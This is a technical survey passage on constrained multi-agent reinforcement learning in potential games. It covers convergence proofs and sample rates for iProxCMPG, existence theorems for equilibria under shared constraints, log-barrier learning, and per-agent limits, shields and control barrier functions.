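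Independent gradient steps failed in this game when each agent projected onto its own feasible response set. In iProxCMPG, the agents project onto a product set again, so their separate reward steps add up to a joint step on $\Phi$, as in the unconstrained proof. Two further features preserve this under the limit:

- The squared distance $\|\pi-\pi^t\|^2$ is a sum over agents, so each agent can compute its own part of the penalty's gradient.
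- All agents see the same cost, so they all follow their reward gradients or all follow their cost gradients.

The inner loop thus produces the same policies as a central computer that increases the penalised potential and switches to lowering the penalised cost when necessary.

### From small movements to an equilibrium

The convergence proof then treats the agents as one optimiser until its last two steps:

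1. The inner loop comes within order $\varepsilon^2$ of the best value of the proximal problem.
2. A round that moves the joint policy by a distance $d$ raises $\Phi$ by about $d^2/(2\eta)$ or more, apart from this error. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, at least one of the first $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ rounds moves the policy by no more than $\varepsilon$.
3. In that round, the penalty has almost no slope at the new policy. The policy therefore nearly satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the original problem: it respects the limit, and for some multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, no valid direction raises $\Phi-\lambda V^c$ by much. The multiplier is close to zero unless the cost is close to the limit.
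4. If these conditions hold for the joint policy, they also hold for each agent's own constrained problem with its partners fixed.
5. An agent facing fixed partners has a single-agent problem, where a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. No agent can therefore gain more than order $\varepsilon$ by a permitted change.

At the best safe pair in the matrix game, the multiplier in the third step is about 1.59, the same value that earlier certified this pair as an equilibrium despite the duality gap.

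The fifth step requires the game to start with positive probability in every state the agents might visit. Otherwise, an agent's gradient could be small only because it rarely reaches the states where its policy is poor.

The third step requires a bounded multiplier. Jordan and colleagues guarantee this by assuming a uniform version of Slater's condition. From any joint policy strictly within the limit, the agents must be able to reduce the penalised cost to $\alpha-\zeta$, with the same $\zeta>0$ for every such policy. In the matrix game, $\zeta=1/14$. They compare this condition to the one for turn-taking, but it is easier to meet in one respect, because the agents may move together and it only has to hold from safe starting policies. The game with three cars and a limit on any collision fails the condition for turn-taking but meets this one.

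### The number of iterations and samples

With exact gradients, there are order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rounds of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ inner steps each, so Jordan and colleagues obtain a total of $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ iterations.

If the agents estimate everything from play, they must keep trying every action with some small probability, because gradient estimates become very noisy when an action is rare. The remaining noise raises the number of inner steps to order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. Each step also needs order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes to estimate the cost, which brings the total to $\varepsilon^{-7}$ up to logarithmic factors. In a poster on the same work, Jordan and colleagues compare the sample rates:

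| Updates | Without constraints | With a shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| In turn | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ |
| Simultaneous | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ |

Halving $\varepsilon$ thus multiplies the bound for simultaneous updates by 128 under a shared limit and by 32 without one. Jordan and colleagues leave open whether this difference is necessary. The constrained rate for taking turns applies to the version that explores safely. Feng and colleagues misstate the rate of iProxCMPG as $\varepsilon^{-5}$. Their own $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rate relies on a turn-based method for the unconstrained games.

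The published proof of these rates has a gap. Its argument that the computed policy is close to the exact solution of the proximal problem requires the policy to satisfy the stricter limit $\alpha-\beta$ almost exactly. The inner loop only guarantees the limit $\alpha$, and a sign error in front of $\beta$ hides the difference. With exact gradients, using a margin of order $\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$ appears to fix the proof without changing the rate. With sampled costs, the same fix would require about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes per step and raise the total to $\varepsilon^{-9}$. The proof therefore does not establish the $\varepsilon^{-7}$ rate, though that rate may still be correct.

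### Factories and energy producers

Jordan and colleagues test the algorithm on two small games with two, four and eight agents. They repeat every experiment 10 times, and each episode has 10 steps.

In the first game, the agents are factories that choose clean or dirty production. Clean production earns 2 and dirty production earns 4. If any factory chooses dirty, the next state is polluted and every factory pays a tax of 4 there. The constraint sets a minimum level of production by assigning a cost of 1 to each clean choice and capping the expected total cost per episode at 12. Without this cap, all factories staying clean is an equilibrium, because one dirty choice earns 2 more now but brings a tax of 4 in the next step. The cap rules this equilibrium out, since two clean factories incur a cost of 20 per episode and eight incur 80. If all factories always choose dirty, the cost is zero,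 and no factory gains by switching alone.

Jordan and colleagues report convergence to a constrained equilibrium that approximately meets the production requirement.

In the second game, small electricity producers each sell between 0 and 4 units per step. Their profit falls as total supply rises, and the state tracks the grid's demand. The constraint caps expected total supply at 16 units per episode. With eight producers, that averages 0.2 units per producer per step. The producers again converge and meet the cap on average, though single episodes can exceed it.

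The simulated algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. The agents use the last inner step instead of a random one, set the tolerance to zero and run only 20 inner steps per round. The outer step size is 0.1, chosen by tuning. The smoothness bound of Leonardos and colleagues would give about 0.00007 for two agents with two actions each, so the theory does not guarantee that the simulated proximal problems are convex. The results are encouraging for the practical version, but it was not compared with a competing algorithm. Learning also requires a lot of data. Each run with the eight factories takes a million episodes, from 20 rounds of 20 steps with 2,500 episodes per step.

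### How independent the agents are

The agents in iProxCMPG exchange no messages and never see one another's actions. They coordinate through the shared cost, which they all use to decide whether to pursue reward or reduce cost. But their estimates of it can differ. If both agents in the matrix game choose action 2 with probability 0.707, and one estimates the cost at 0.49 while the other estimates 0.51, the first raises its probability and the second lowers its own. The combined update then follows neither the gradient of the potential nor that of the cost.

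A common signal is easy to provide in some applications. A grid operator could publish the total supply, and a regulator could publish how many factories produced cleanly. At a crossing, both cars notice a collision, but they may disagree about a near miss. If the cost depends on near misses, each car's own sensors are not enough to provide a common signal.

All agents must also run the same algorithm, which Jordan and colleagues acknowledge could count as implicit coordination. In practice, the agents also need the same schedule of rounds and tolerances.

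The proof also assumes that all agents draw the same inner step at the end of each round, because policies from different steps may be unsafe together even if each step's joint policy is safe. Suppose the agents in the matrix game pass through $(0.80,0.62)$ and later $(0.75,0.66)$ in one round. Both pairs cost slightly less than 0.5. But if agent 1 keeps its policy from the earlier step and agent 2 keeps its policy from the later one, the cost is 0.528. A common random seed avoids this problem without communication during learning, although someone has to distribute the seed.

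It is also hard for the agents to know when to stop. The theorem guarantees that some round, not necessarily the last, produces an approximate equilibrium. The proof identifies such a round by how little the joint policy changes, but each agent observes only the change in its own policy.

Like turn-taking, iProxCMPG needs a safe starting policy, but this one must be strictly within the limit. Jordan and colleagues note that finding such a policy may be as hard as finding the best joint policy in a cooperative game, and they know of no method guaranteed to do that in their setting. With a single constraint the search is simpler, but it requires a central planner.

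iProxCMPG can violate the constraints during a run even if it starts from a safe policy. To estimate costs and gradients, the agents have to play the policies of the inner loop, and these can exceed the limit, as in the matrix game. The tolerance $\delta_k$ even permits this at the start of each round. Feng and colleagues describe the policies that iProxCMPG samples as always feasible, which is true of exact proximal solutions but not of every inner-loop policy. In the sampled version, the guarantee for the policy at the end of a round holds only in expectation.

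### Private limits and private costs

Suppose both cars at the crossing observe the same collision probability, but car 1 accepts only 0.05 while car 2 accepts 0.1. At a probability of 0.07, car 1 follows its cost gradient and car 2 follows its reward gradient. The separate updates no longer make one joint step, so the proof fails. In this simple game, the cars would probably still move towards $(0.05,1)$, the only equilibrium, but that may not happen in other games.

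Jordan and colleagues suggest that the agents could reveal their limits and all use the strictest one. The final policy then satisfies every agent's limit but does not generally solve the original game. With a common limit of 0.05, equal cars end at about $(0.224,0.224)$. Car 2's own limit would let it double its probability, so it has a reason to deviate.

The problem is harder when agents have different cost functions. An agent within its own limit may keep pursuing reward without any signal that it is raising a partner's cost. Jordan and colleagues consider a case in which the costs differ but have a potential of their own. The separate cost gradients then add up to a joint gradient. But each agent observes only its own cost and does not know the potential, so it cannot tell whether the joint constraint holds or when to switch. Jordan and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

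### Later methods

Some later methods do not need an exact potential but require more computation in each round. Das and Eksin's *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* allows the change in the potential to differ from an agent's gain by up to a fixed amount. The agents compute best responses with a solver for single-agent constrained problems.

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) does not require the game to have a potential function. In one example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each must spend part of the time resting. Like the multiplier method for locally constrained games, the paper's method produces a sequence of changing policies, which meets the constraints in the long run with probability 1. But it relies on an existing solver to find a Nash equilibrium for every value of the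 multipliers, which is intractable in general games, and there is no bound on how long learning takes.

Assuming a potential is therefore valuable even without constraints. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* proves, under a standard hardness assumption, that independent learners in general Markov games cannot accurately find even a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. In this weaker kind of equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to follow the common signal before seeing its recommended action. The paper's algorithm for such games takes sub-exponential time.

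Jordan and Kamgarpour keep the potential and the shared constraint but replace the switching rule with a barrier that holds every update within the limit. Their agents also update simultaneously and need $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ iterations, but this result covers only games whose state does not change, and it assumes exact gradients.

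## Staying inside the feasible set: log barriers and the existence of equilibria

Jordan and Kamgarpour's barrier is a reward term that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. But agents can learn an equilibrium only if one exists, which is not certain under coupled constraints.

### When every agent always has a permitted choice

Debreu's theorem of 1952 covers agents whose options depend on what the others do. Calderón and Cotrina (2023), in *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*, give the version that Arrow and Debreu later used. An equilibrium exists under three conditions:

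- Each agent chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.
- Each agent's reward is continuous and, for fixed choices of the others, has a single peak or plateau in the agent's own choice (it is quasi-concave).
- Each agent's feasible response set is closed, convex and never empty, and it changes continuously with the others' choices.

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that there is a joint choice in which every agent makes its best permitted response. Each agent's choice is therefore in its feasible response set, so the joint choice is safe.

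The two cars at the crossing meet these conditions even though their joint safe region is not convex. Either car can always wait, and the upper end of car 1's permitted interval, $\min(1,0.1/q)$, changes continuously with $q$. The theorem allows the cars to have different limits. It does not cover the game with three cars and a limit on any collision, where the other two cars can leave the third with no permitted response.

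Continuity can also fail. If the cars must never collide, car 1 may do anything when $q=0$ but must always wait whenever $q$ is positive. An equilibrium still exists, for example $(1,0)$, but the theorem does not apply. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes that such continuity conditions are often too strong.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive the non-emptiness condition is. Blagojević and Schütte (2025), in *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem*, call it very mild. Their theorem drops convexity, so an agent's best responses may form a cross, for example, but it still requires that every agent always have a permitted choice. Jordan and Kamgarpour consider this requirement restrictive because, under a safety limit, some agents' violations can leave the others with no permitted response.

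### When the joint region is convex

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists under shared constraints if the joint feasible set is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, and each agent's reward is continuous and concave in its own choice. This holds even if an agent has no feasible response to some choices by the other agents, or if its set of feasible responses changes discontinuously as their choices vary.

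Calderón and Cotrina describe a convex region where agent 2's allowed choices change abruptly when agent 1 moves slightly. Agent 1 chooses a point on a half-disc at height 0, and agent 2 chooses a height between 0 and 1. The region is the smallest convex set that contains the half-disc and a vertical pole at one of its corners. If agent 1 chooses that corner, agent 2 may choose any height. If agent 1 moves slightly along the curved edge, agent 2 has to choose 0. Debreu's theorem therefore does not apply directly, but Rosen's does.

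They also derive Rosen's theorem from the existence theorem for ordinary games, using two artificial players who each choose a whole joint strategy from the feasible set $F$:

1. The first player chooses $x$ and wants it as close as possible to the second player's choice $y$.
2. The second player chooses $y$ to maximise $\sum_i u_i(y_i,x_{-i})$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s reward.

Both players choose from the same fixed convex set, so this ordinary game has an equilibrium, and in it $x=y$. At that equilibrium, the second player cannot gain by changing only agent $i$'s part of $y$ within $F$, so no agent in the original game can gain by a permitted change. The argument needs $F$ to be convex, so it does not apply to the crossing or the matrix game.

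### Constraints that are well behaved one agent at a time

Jordan and Kamgarpour try to avoid assuming either Debreu's non-empty responses or Rosen's convex region. Their theorem is for shared constraints and requires each agent's reward to be concave in that agent's own choice, and each cost to be convex in it. It also requires that, wherever some constraints are tight, every agent can loosen all of them at once by moving its own choice in some direction.

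Two of their examples show what this condition does. In both, each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. The first constraint is

$$(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)\ge 0,$$

which leaves two squares that touch at the centre. At the centre neither agent can loosen the constraint alone, so the condition fails. Agent 2's options also jump there: it may choose any number if $x_1=\tfrac12$, but only numbers of at least $\tfrac12$ if $x_1$ is slightly higher.

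The condition is not necessary, however, because any game with concave rewards on these two squares has an equilibrium. By Rosen's theorem, each square has an equilibrium, and any such equilibrium other than the centre is also an equilibrium of the whole region. If the centre is the only equilibrium of both squares, no agent gains by moving up or down from it, so it is also an equilibrium of the whole region.

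In the other example, the same product must lie between two positive thresholds, which leaves two separate curved bands in opposite corners of the unit square. The region is not convex, and if one agent chooses $\tfrac12$, the other has no permitted response. Neither older theorem applies directly, but the boundary condition holds.

The proof relies on contractibility. A region is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. A disc is contractible, but a ring is not, because the hole is in the way. A continuous map from a closed, bounded and contractible region of this kind to itself has a fixed point. For two agents, Jordan and Kamgarpour shrink a connected piece of the feasible set in two stages:

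1. They move every point along agent 2's axis to the middle of agent 2's permitted choices. These choices form a convex set, so the points stay inside the region.
2. They move agent 1's choice in a straight line towards a central value, while agent 2's choice stays in the middle of whatever is then permitted.

The agents then take turns making best responses. If no agent changes its choice during a full round, none has a better permitted response, so the joint choice is an equilibrium.

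### A counterexample to the theorem

A stable outcome does not always exist in this setting if each agent chooses more than one number, although Jordan and Kamgarpour say that one always does in their plain-language summary for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

Let two agents choose points $x$ and $y$ in a disc of radius 1, under the shared constraint

$$x\cdot y\ge\tfrac12 .$$

The inner product $x\cdot y$ is the product of the points' distances from the centre and the cosine of the angle between them. The agents must therefore choose points away from the centre and in roughly the same direction from it. Agent 1 earns $x\cdot Ry$ and agent 2 earns $y\cdot Rx$, where $R$ rotates a point 30° anticlockwise around the centre.

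Rewards and constraint are linear in each agent's own choice. When the constraint is tight, agent 1 can loosen it by moving in the direction of $y$, and agent 2 by moving in the direction of $x$. All of the theorem's conditions hold. Each agent's best permitted response is always on the edge of the disc, and when both agents are on the edge, each does best exactly 30° ahead of the other. The constraint allows this angle because $\cos 30°\approx 0.87$. They cannot both be ahead, so there is no equilibrium.

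The proof fails in the second stage of the shrinking. Agent 2 has a permitted response only if $x$ is at least $\tfrac12$ from the centre, so the possible values of $x$ form a ring, and a straight line between two of them can cross the hole.

One could strengthen the condition by requiring that the loosening direction keep the agent within its own set of choices. This excludes the counterexample, where an agent on the rim may have to leave the disc to loosen the constraint. But an agent could then always create slack, and its new choice would stay safe if the others moved slightly. The set of others' choices to which it has a safe response would therefore have no boundary, so it would contain all of their choices, as in Debreu's case.

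The theorem is correct for two agents that choose one number each, because the possible values of $x_1$ in a connected piece form an interval. In that case one can also restrict the agents to one piece, such as one of the curved bands, and apply Debreu's theorem there. The new theorem also does not cover every case that Rosen's does. If the feasible set is a disc inside the unit square, agent 1 cannot loosen the constraint at the topmost point by moving sideways, so the boundary condition fails even though the disc is convex.

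### Separate limits without an equilibrium

Jordan and Kamgarpour restrict their theorem to shared constraints because of a simple game in which each agent has its own constraint. Two agents choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and each tries to minimize its own number. Agent 1's constraint is $x_2\ge 0.5$, and agent 2's is $x_1\ge 0.5$.

The safe pairs are those in which both numbers are at least 0.5. At any of them, agent 1 has an incentive to lower $x_1$ to 0. This violates agent 2's constraint but not agent 1's own, which only concerns $x_2$. Agent 2 has the same incentive to lower $x_2$, so no safe pair is an equilibrium. If both agents had to respect both constraints, $(0.5,0.5)$ would be an equilibrium.

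The game's rewards and constraints are linear, but Debreu's theorem does not cover it because agent 1 has no permitted response when $x_2<0.5$.

### Existence in Markov games

In a Markov game, an agent's expected reward need not be concave in its own policy, and Jordan and Kamgarpour leave such games to future work. Altman and Shwartz addressed whether equilibria exist in constrained Markov games in 2000. This question is much easier when the game has a potential.

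Das and Eksin prove that an approximate potential can guarantee an approximate equilibrium. If $\Phi$ is continuous, its changes match each agent's gains to within $\kappa$, and at least one joint policy is safe, then for every $\varepsilon>\kappa$ there is an $\varepsilon$-approximate constrained Nash equilibrium in policies that do not change over time. The joint feasible set is closed and bounded, so $\Phi$ has a maximum on it. If an agent could gain more than $\varepsilon$ at that maximum by a permitted change, $\Phi$ would rise by more than $\varepsilon-\kappa>0$, which is impossible.

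With $\kappa=0$, this is the familiar result that a safe joint policy with the highest potential is an exact equilibrium. The argument holds without convexity or non-empty responses, so it also covers the three cars. The counterexample with the discs has no potential, so it does not affect the learning algorithm below, which applies only to potential games.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than proving it exists. Das and Eksin's turn-based algorithm needs $\varepsilon>4\kappa$. For two agents with rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, they bound the number of rounds by 320 with an exact potential ($\kappa=0$) and by 534 with $\kappa=0.05$. The bound grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches 0.125.

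### A reward that falls at the boundary

Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm gives every agent the modified reward

$$B_i(x)=u_i(x)+\eta\sum_j\log\big(\alpha_j-c_j(x)\big),$$

where $c_j$ is a shared cost, $\alpha_j$ its limit, and $\eta>0$ now stands for the weight of the barrier. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack $\alpha_j-c_j(x)$ shrinks to zero. In each round, all agents update simultaneously:

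$$x_i\leftarrow\mathrm{Proj}_{X_i}\big[x_i+\tau\,\nabla_{x_i}B_i(x)\big].$$

Each agent $i$ projects onto its own fixed set $X_i$, so it does not need to know its feasible response set. The barrier's gradient keeps agents away from the constraint limit. For a single constraint with slack $s$, this gradient is $-\eta\nabla_{x_i}c/s$, which doubles when the slack halves.

Every agent adds the same barrier, because the constraints are shared. If $\Phi$ is a potential of the original game,

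$$\Phi^\eta(x)=\Phi(x)+\eta\sum_j\log\big(\alpha_j-c_j(x)\big)$$

is therefore a potential of the modified game, and the gradient of $B_i$ with respect to agent $i$'s choice equals that of $\Phi^\eta$. The projections also combine, because the sets $X_i$ form a product. The simultaneous updates are thus exactly one gradient step on $\Phi^\eta$, as in the proof for games without coupled constraints.

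### Steps that use at most half the slack

A barrier alone does not make a simultaneous update safe, because a long step can jump over it. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore choose the step size anew in every round. Let $s$ be the smallest slack of any constraint, $n$ the number of agents, $b$ the number of constraints, and $L$ a bound on the slopes of all rewards and costs. The step size is at most

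$$\tau\le\frac{s^2}{2nL^2(s+\eta b)}.$$

(This is the formula from the paper's appendix. The main text prints a different one, which the appendix calls a typo.)

The slope of $B_i$ is at most $L(s+\eta b)/s$, so one agent's step can raise any cost by at most $\tau L^2(s+\eta b)/s$. When all $n$ agents move together, the total increase is at most $s/2$. At least half of the slack therefore remains after every round, and agents that start strictly within the limit stay there.

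This solves the problem that arose when both agents used the same slack. The factor $n$ in the denominator divides the allowance among the agents, even though none of them sees what the others do. They all observe the same slack, so they can compute the same step size if they know $n$, $L$ and the other constants beforehand.

A separate upper bound on $\tau$ ensures that the step raises $\Phi^\eta$. Near the limit, the barrier's curvature grows on the order of $\eta/s^2$, and the step size must be small compared with the inverse of that curvature.

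### From safe steps to an equilibrium

Steps could become so short that the agents never arrive. To exclude this, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that near the limit there is always a joint direction that loosens the nearly tight constraints at no less than a fixed rate. The proof then has four steps:

1. When the slack is much smaller than $\eta$, the barrier's slope outweighs that of the rewards and pushes the agents back. The slack therefore never falls below a fixed multiple of $\eta$.
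2. The step size is then also at least a fixed multiple of $\eta$.
3. Each update raises $\Phi^\eta$ by at least $\tau/2$ times the squared length of its gradient, not counting directions that the projection blocks. Since $\Phi^\eta$ is bounded above, with $\eta=\varepsilon$ this length falls to order $\varepsilon$ in at least one of the first $O(\varepsilon^{-3})$ rounds.
4. Where the gradient of $\Phi^\eta$ is small, concavity implies that no agent can gain much more than $\eta b$ by a permitted change.

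(In the third step, the published proof bounds the distance the agents move. That is not enough, because short steps also make this distance small. The same calculation works if one uses the gradient instead, and it gives the same rate.)

Without coupled constraints, the corresponding rate for concave potential games is $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$. The extra factor of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ comes from the short steps near the boundary. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 8, compared with 4 without coupled constraints and 16 for iProxCMPG with exact gradients.

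The constants can be very large. The first step guarantees a slack of some multiple of $\eta$, but that multiple shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even with the matrix game's single constraint, the theory guarantees a slack of only about $0.003\eta$, while the agents settle at more than $0.6\eta$.

### The matrix game with a barrier

In the matrix game, the agents earn $3-p-q+3pq$ and must keep $pq\le\tfrac12$. Agent 1's modified gradient is

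$$3q-1-\frac{\eta q}{\tfrac12-pq}.$$

At $(0.5,0.5)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the reward contributes 0.5 to each agent's gradient and the barrier contributes −0.2, so both agents raise their probabilities. The permitted step size is only about 0.0056, so they move to about 0.502.

They come to rest where the gradient is zero. With equal probabilities $x$, this means

$$3x-1=\frac{\eta x}{\tfrac12-x^2}.$$

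| Barrier weight $\eta$ | Resting point $p=q$ | Cost | Reward | Most one agent could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.658 | 0.432 | 2.982 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.703 | 0.494 | 3.076 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.707 | 0.499 | 3.085 | 0.001 |
| Best safe pair | 0.707 | 0.5 | 3.086 | 0 |

The last column equals $\eta$ exactly. With slack $s$, agent 1 may raise $p$ by at most $s/q$, and each unit of increase earns $3q-1=\eta q/s$, so the gain is $\eta$. For both $\eta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the agents need a few hundred rounds to get within 0.001 of the resting point with the theorem's step sizes.

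The resting point is stable if the agents' probabilities differ slightly. Even agents that start just inside one end of the arc of equilibria, near $(1,0.5)$, move to the middle. Agents that take turns would stay near that end.

A start below 1/3 on the diagonal leads to $(0,0)$ instead. Action 2 does not pay there, and the barrier only adds to the incentive to avoid it. It also moves the dividing point up slightly, to about 0.367 for $\eta=0.1$ and 0.336 for $\eta=0.01$. So two agents that start at 0.35 reach the better equilibrium with the weaker barrier but not with the stronger one. (With $\eta=0.1$ this costs them nothing, because $(0,0)$ earns 3 and the other resting point only 2.98.)

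At the crossing, the even split is unstable. If one car starts with a slightly higher probability, the difference grows. With $\eta=0.01$, the cars settle at $(1,0.09)$ or $(0.09,1)$. The barrier protects only agents that learn together, so cars trained in different runs can still be unsafe as a pair.

### Two simulations

Jordan and Kamgarpour test the algorithm on two static games and measure the largest gain any agent could obtain by a permitted change.

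In the first, two agents contribute efforts $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 to a common task. Their shared reward rises with total effort but falls when efforts are unequal or very high. The constraint $x_1x_2\le 0.15$ makes the feasible region nonconvex. The agents stay inside this region throughout and settle near its boundary, where the largest gain approaches zero.

In the other game, five agents each send between 0 and 10 units of traffic along their own path through a network. Every unit earns 42, and agents pay for congestion on the links they use, for example $5z^2+z$ on a link with total traffic $z$. Two links have capacities of 2.7 and 7, and all agents start with half a unit. The largest gain again falls to zero, and the traffic on both links stays below capacity in every round.

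The routing game is a fairly easy test because a central planner could solve it with standard convex optimisation. Its potential is concave, and its feasible region is convex because the capacity limits apply to sums. Only the two-agent game tests the algorithm on a non-convex region. Neither experiment compares the algorithm with another method or includes noisy measurements.

### What the barrier cannot do

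The safety guarantee assumes that agents know the slack and the gradients exactly. If they have to estimate them from play, they need more precision as they approach the limit. In the matrix game with $\eta=0.01$, the agents settle at a slack of about 0.006. To estimate the cost with a standard error of a tenth of that, they would need about 600,000 plays per round. With $\eta=0.1$, they would need about 5,000. Jordan and Kamgarpour name noisy feedback as the next problem to solve.

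The guarantee also limits only the expected cost, and it excludes a limit of zero, where the logarithm is undefined for every policy.

Without a potential, the agents' separate gradient steps do not climb a shared function. The steps would still be safe, because the bound on how much slack they use does not depend on the potential, but the agents might cycle forever.

The agents must also start strictly within every limit. At the crossing they can do this by waiting, but finding a safe start is NP-hard in general. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite a 1986 result by Witsenhausen, which applies even to two agents and constraints that are linear in each agent's choice. These constraint functions reach their extreme values at corners of the agents' sets. If each agent chooses $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, its set has $2^k$ corners, and no known method avoids searching exponentially many of them in the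 worst case. Somebody has to find a single starting point for all the agents to use, but each agent then only has to know its own part of it.

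## Separate limits and safety filters for each agent

A barrier keeps the shared limit and controls how the agents move underneath it. A designer can instead remove the coupling by choosing a product set inside the joint feasible set and giving each agent its own part of it as a fixed limit. Such a limit depends only on the agent's own policy. (The separate limits in the zero-sum hardness results were different, because each still depended on the opponent's choice.)

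### Fixed limits in the matrix game

In the matrix game, where the probabilities of action 2 must satisfy $pq\le 1/2$, the designer picks two numbers with $ab=1/2$ and requires

$$p\le a,\qquad q\le b.$$

The cost then never exceeds 1/2, however the agents update. With $a=b=0.707$, simultaneous best responses from $(0.5,0.5)$ take both agents to 0.707, the best safe product policy, with a reward of 3.09. Without separate limits, the same responses led to twice the permitted cost. Gradient steps of $\eta=0.1$ take both agents through 0.55, 0.615 and 0.70 to 0.707, where they stay. Neither agent needs to know its partner's policy, observe the shared cost or wait for a turn.

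With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, agent 1 rises to 1, agent 2 stays at 0.5, and the reward is only 3.0. Each point on the arc of safe equilibria is the corner of one such rectangle, and agents that start at $(0.5,0.5)$ always move to that corner. The designer therefore selects the equilibrium by choosing the split. The best split is easy to find here, but finding it in a larger game may require solving much of the original problem.

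Fixed limits also make separately trained agents safe together, as long as all runs use the same split. If agent 1 comes from a team with limits $(1,0.5)$ and agent 2 from a team with limits $(0.707,0.707)$, their cost can reach 0.707.

### A split that changes with the state

Suppose the collision limit $pq\le 0.1$ applies whenever two cars meet at the crossing, and each car's probability of entering is capped at 0.316. Suppose also that the other road is empty in 80% of car 1's approaches. If the cap applies even when the other road is empty, car 1 has to wait in 68% of its approaches, usually with no other car there.

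The designer can avoid this waste by letting the limits depend on the state $s$:

$$p(s)\le a(s),\qquad q(s)\le b(s),\qquad a(s)\,b(s)\le 0.1\ \text{ for every } s.$$

If car 1 may always go when the other road is empty and keeps its limit of 0.316 otherwise, it goes in about 86% of its approaches. A traffic light improves on this by setting the limits to $(1,0)$ when it is green for car 1 and $(0,1)$ when it is green for car 2. If each car gets green in half of the meetings, car 1 goes in 90% of its approaches and the cars never collide. The permitted choices form a product set in each state, so as long as both cars read the light correctly, each only has to follow its own rule for the colour it sees.

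Software can search for such product sets. A shield is a program that blocks actions that could break a safety rule. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) divides one central shield into a separate shield for each agent, and the agents don't have to communicate. The method starts from a safe joint action in each state and adds actions to each agent's permitted set as long as every combination of permitted actions stays safe. If it starts from (wait, wait) at the crossing, the first car it considers gets permission to go, and the other must then always wait.

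The first example in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) is a game with the same structure as the crossing. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever its partner does, both cars must always wait. The paper's remedy is a contract with one promise per agent. For example, if car 2 promises to always wait, car 1 may go. Before using a contract, the method checks that the promises together imply the safety rule and that the agents can keep all of them at once. It then turns the promises into a separate list of permitted actions for each agent.

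A promise can refer to the order of events, so a contract can describe a right of way that changes over time. During training, a learning rule chooses the split by trying contracts from a library already certified as safe and favouring those that bring the team more reward. The method can recover the best safe deterministic policy only if the library contains a contract that allows it.

*Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* describes shields that merge and split as the state changes, so robots that are close together can coordinate while distant robots don't restrict one another.

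### Budgets that add up

Dividing a limit is simplest if each agent moves through its own states, unaffected by the others, and the shared cost is the sum of the agents' own costs:

$$V^c(\pi)=V^{c_1}(\pi_1)+\dots+V^{c_n}(\pi_n)\le\alpha.$$

The designer chooses budgets $b_1,\dots,b_n$ that add up to $\alpha$ and requires $V^{c_i}(\pi_i)\le b_i$ from each agent. When several agents change their policies at once, the total cost changes by exactly the sum of the individual changes, so the extra term $\Delta p\,\Delta q$ that caused trouble in the matrix game does not arise.

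Budgets also trade one for one, so if one agent gives up 0.1, another can use exactly 0.1 more. In the matrix game, the amount agent 2 gains depends on agent 1's starting limit. Lowering agent 1's limit from 1 to 0.9 lets agent 2's limit rise from 0.5 to 0.556, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 lets agent 2's limit rise from 0.833 to 1.

The choice of budgets still affects the reward. Suppose two transmitters on separate channels share an average power of 1 and earn $\log(1+4x_1)$ and $\log(1+x_2)$ from powers $x_1$ and $x_2$. Equal budgets give a total reward of 1.50. At these budgets, reward increases at a rate of 1.33 per unit of power for the first transmitter and 0.67 for the second, so the designer should move power to the first. The rates are equal at budgets of 0.875 and 0.125, where the total reward is 1.62.

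These marginal values are the Lagrange multipliers of each agent's separate problem. If each agent's reward depends only on its own policy, the highest reward it can achieve is a concave function of its budget, by the argument Paternain and colleagues used for a single agent. A coordinator can therefore find the best division by repeatedly moving budget from agents with low multipliers to agents with high ones.

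Separate limits fail if the agents influence one another's states, for example if one delivery robot blocks another's usual route and pushes the second robot over its energy budget.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

Robots usually must stay within a limit at every moment, not only on average. A safety filter checks each action a learned policy outputs. It passes permitted actions unchanged and replaces any other action with a nearby permitted one.

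Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's state $x$ that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states. In every safe state, the robot must also have some available control $u$ with

$$\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma>0$ is a constant. The robot may approach the boundary of the safe region, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer. If it always obeys the inequality, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$ and never becomes negative.

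*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses a similar condition with $h^3$ in place of $h$. Of the controls that satisfy this condition, its filter chooses the one closest to the desired control. For the paper's robots this is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly.

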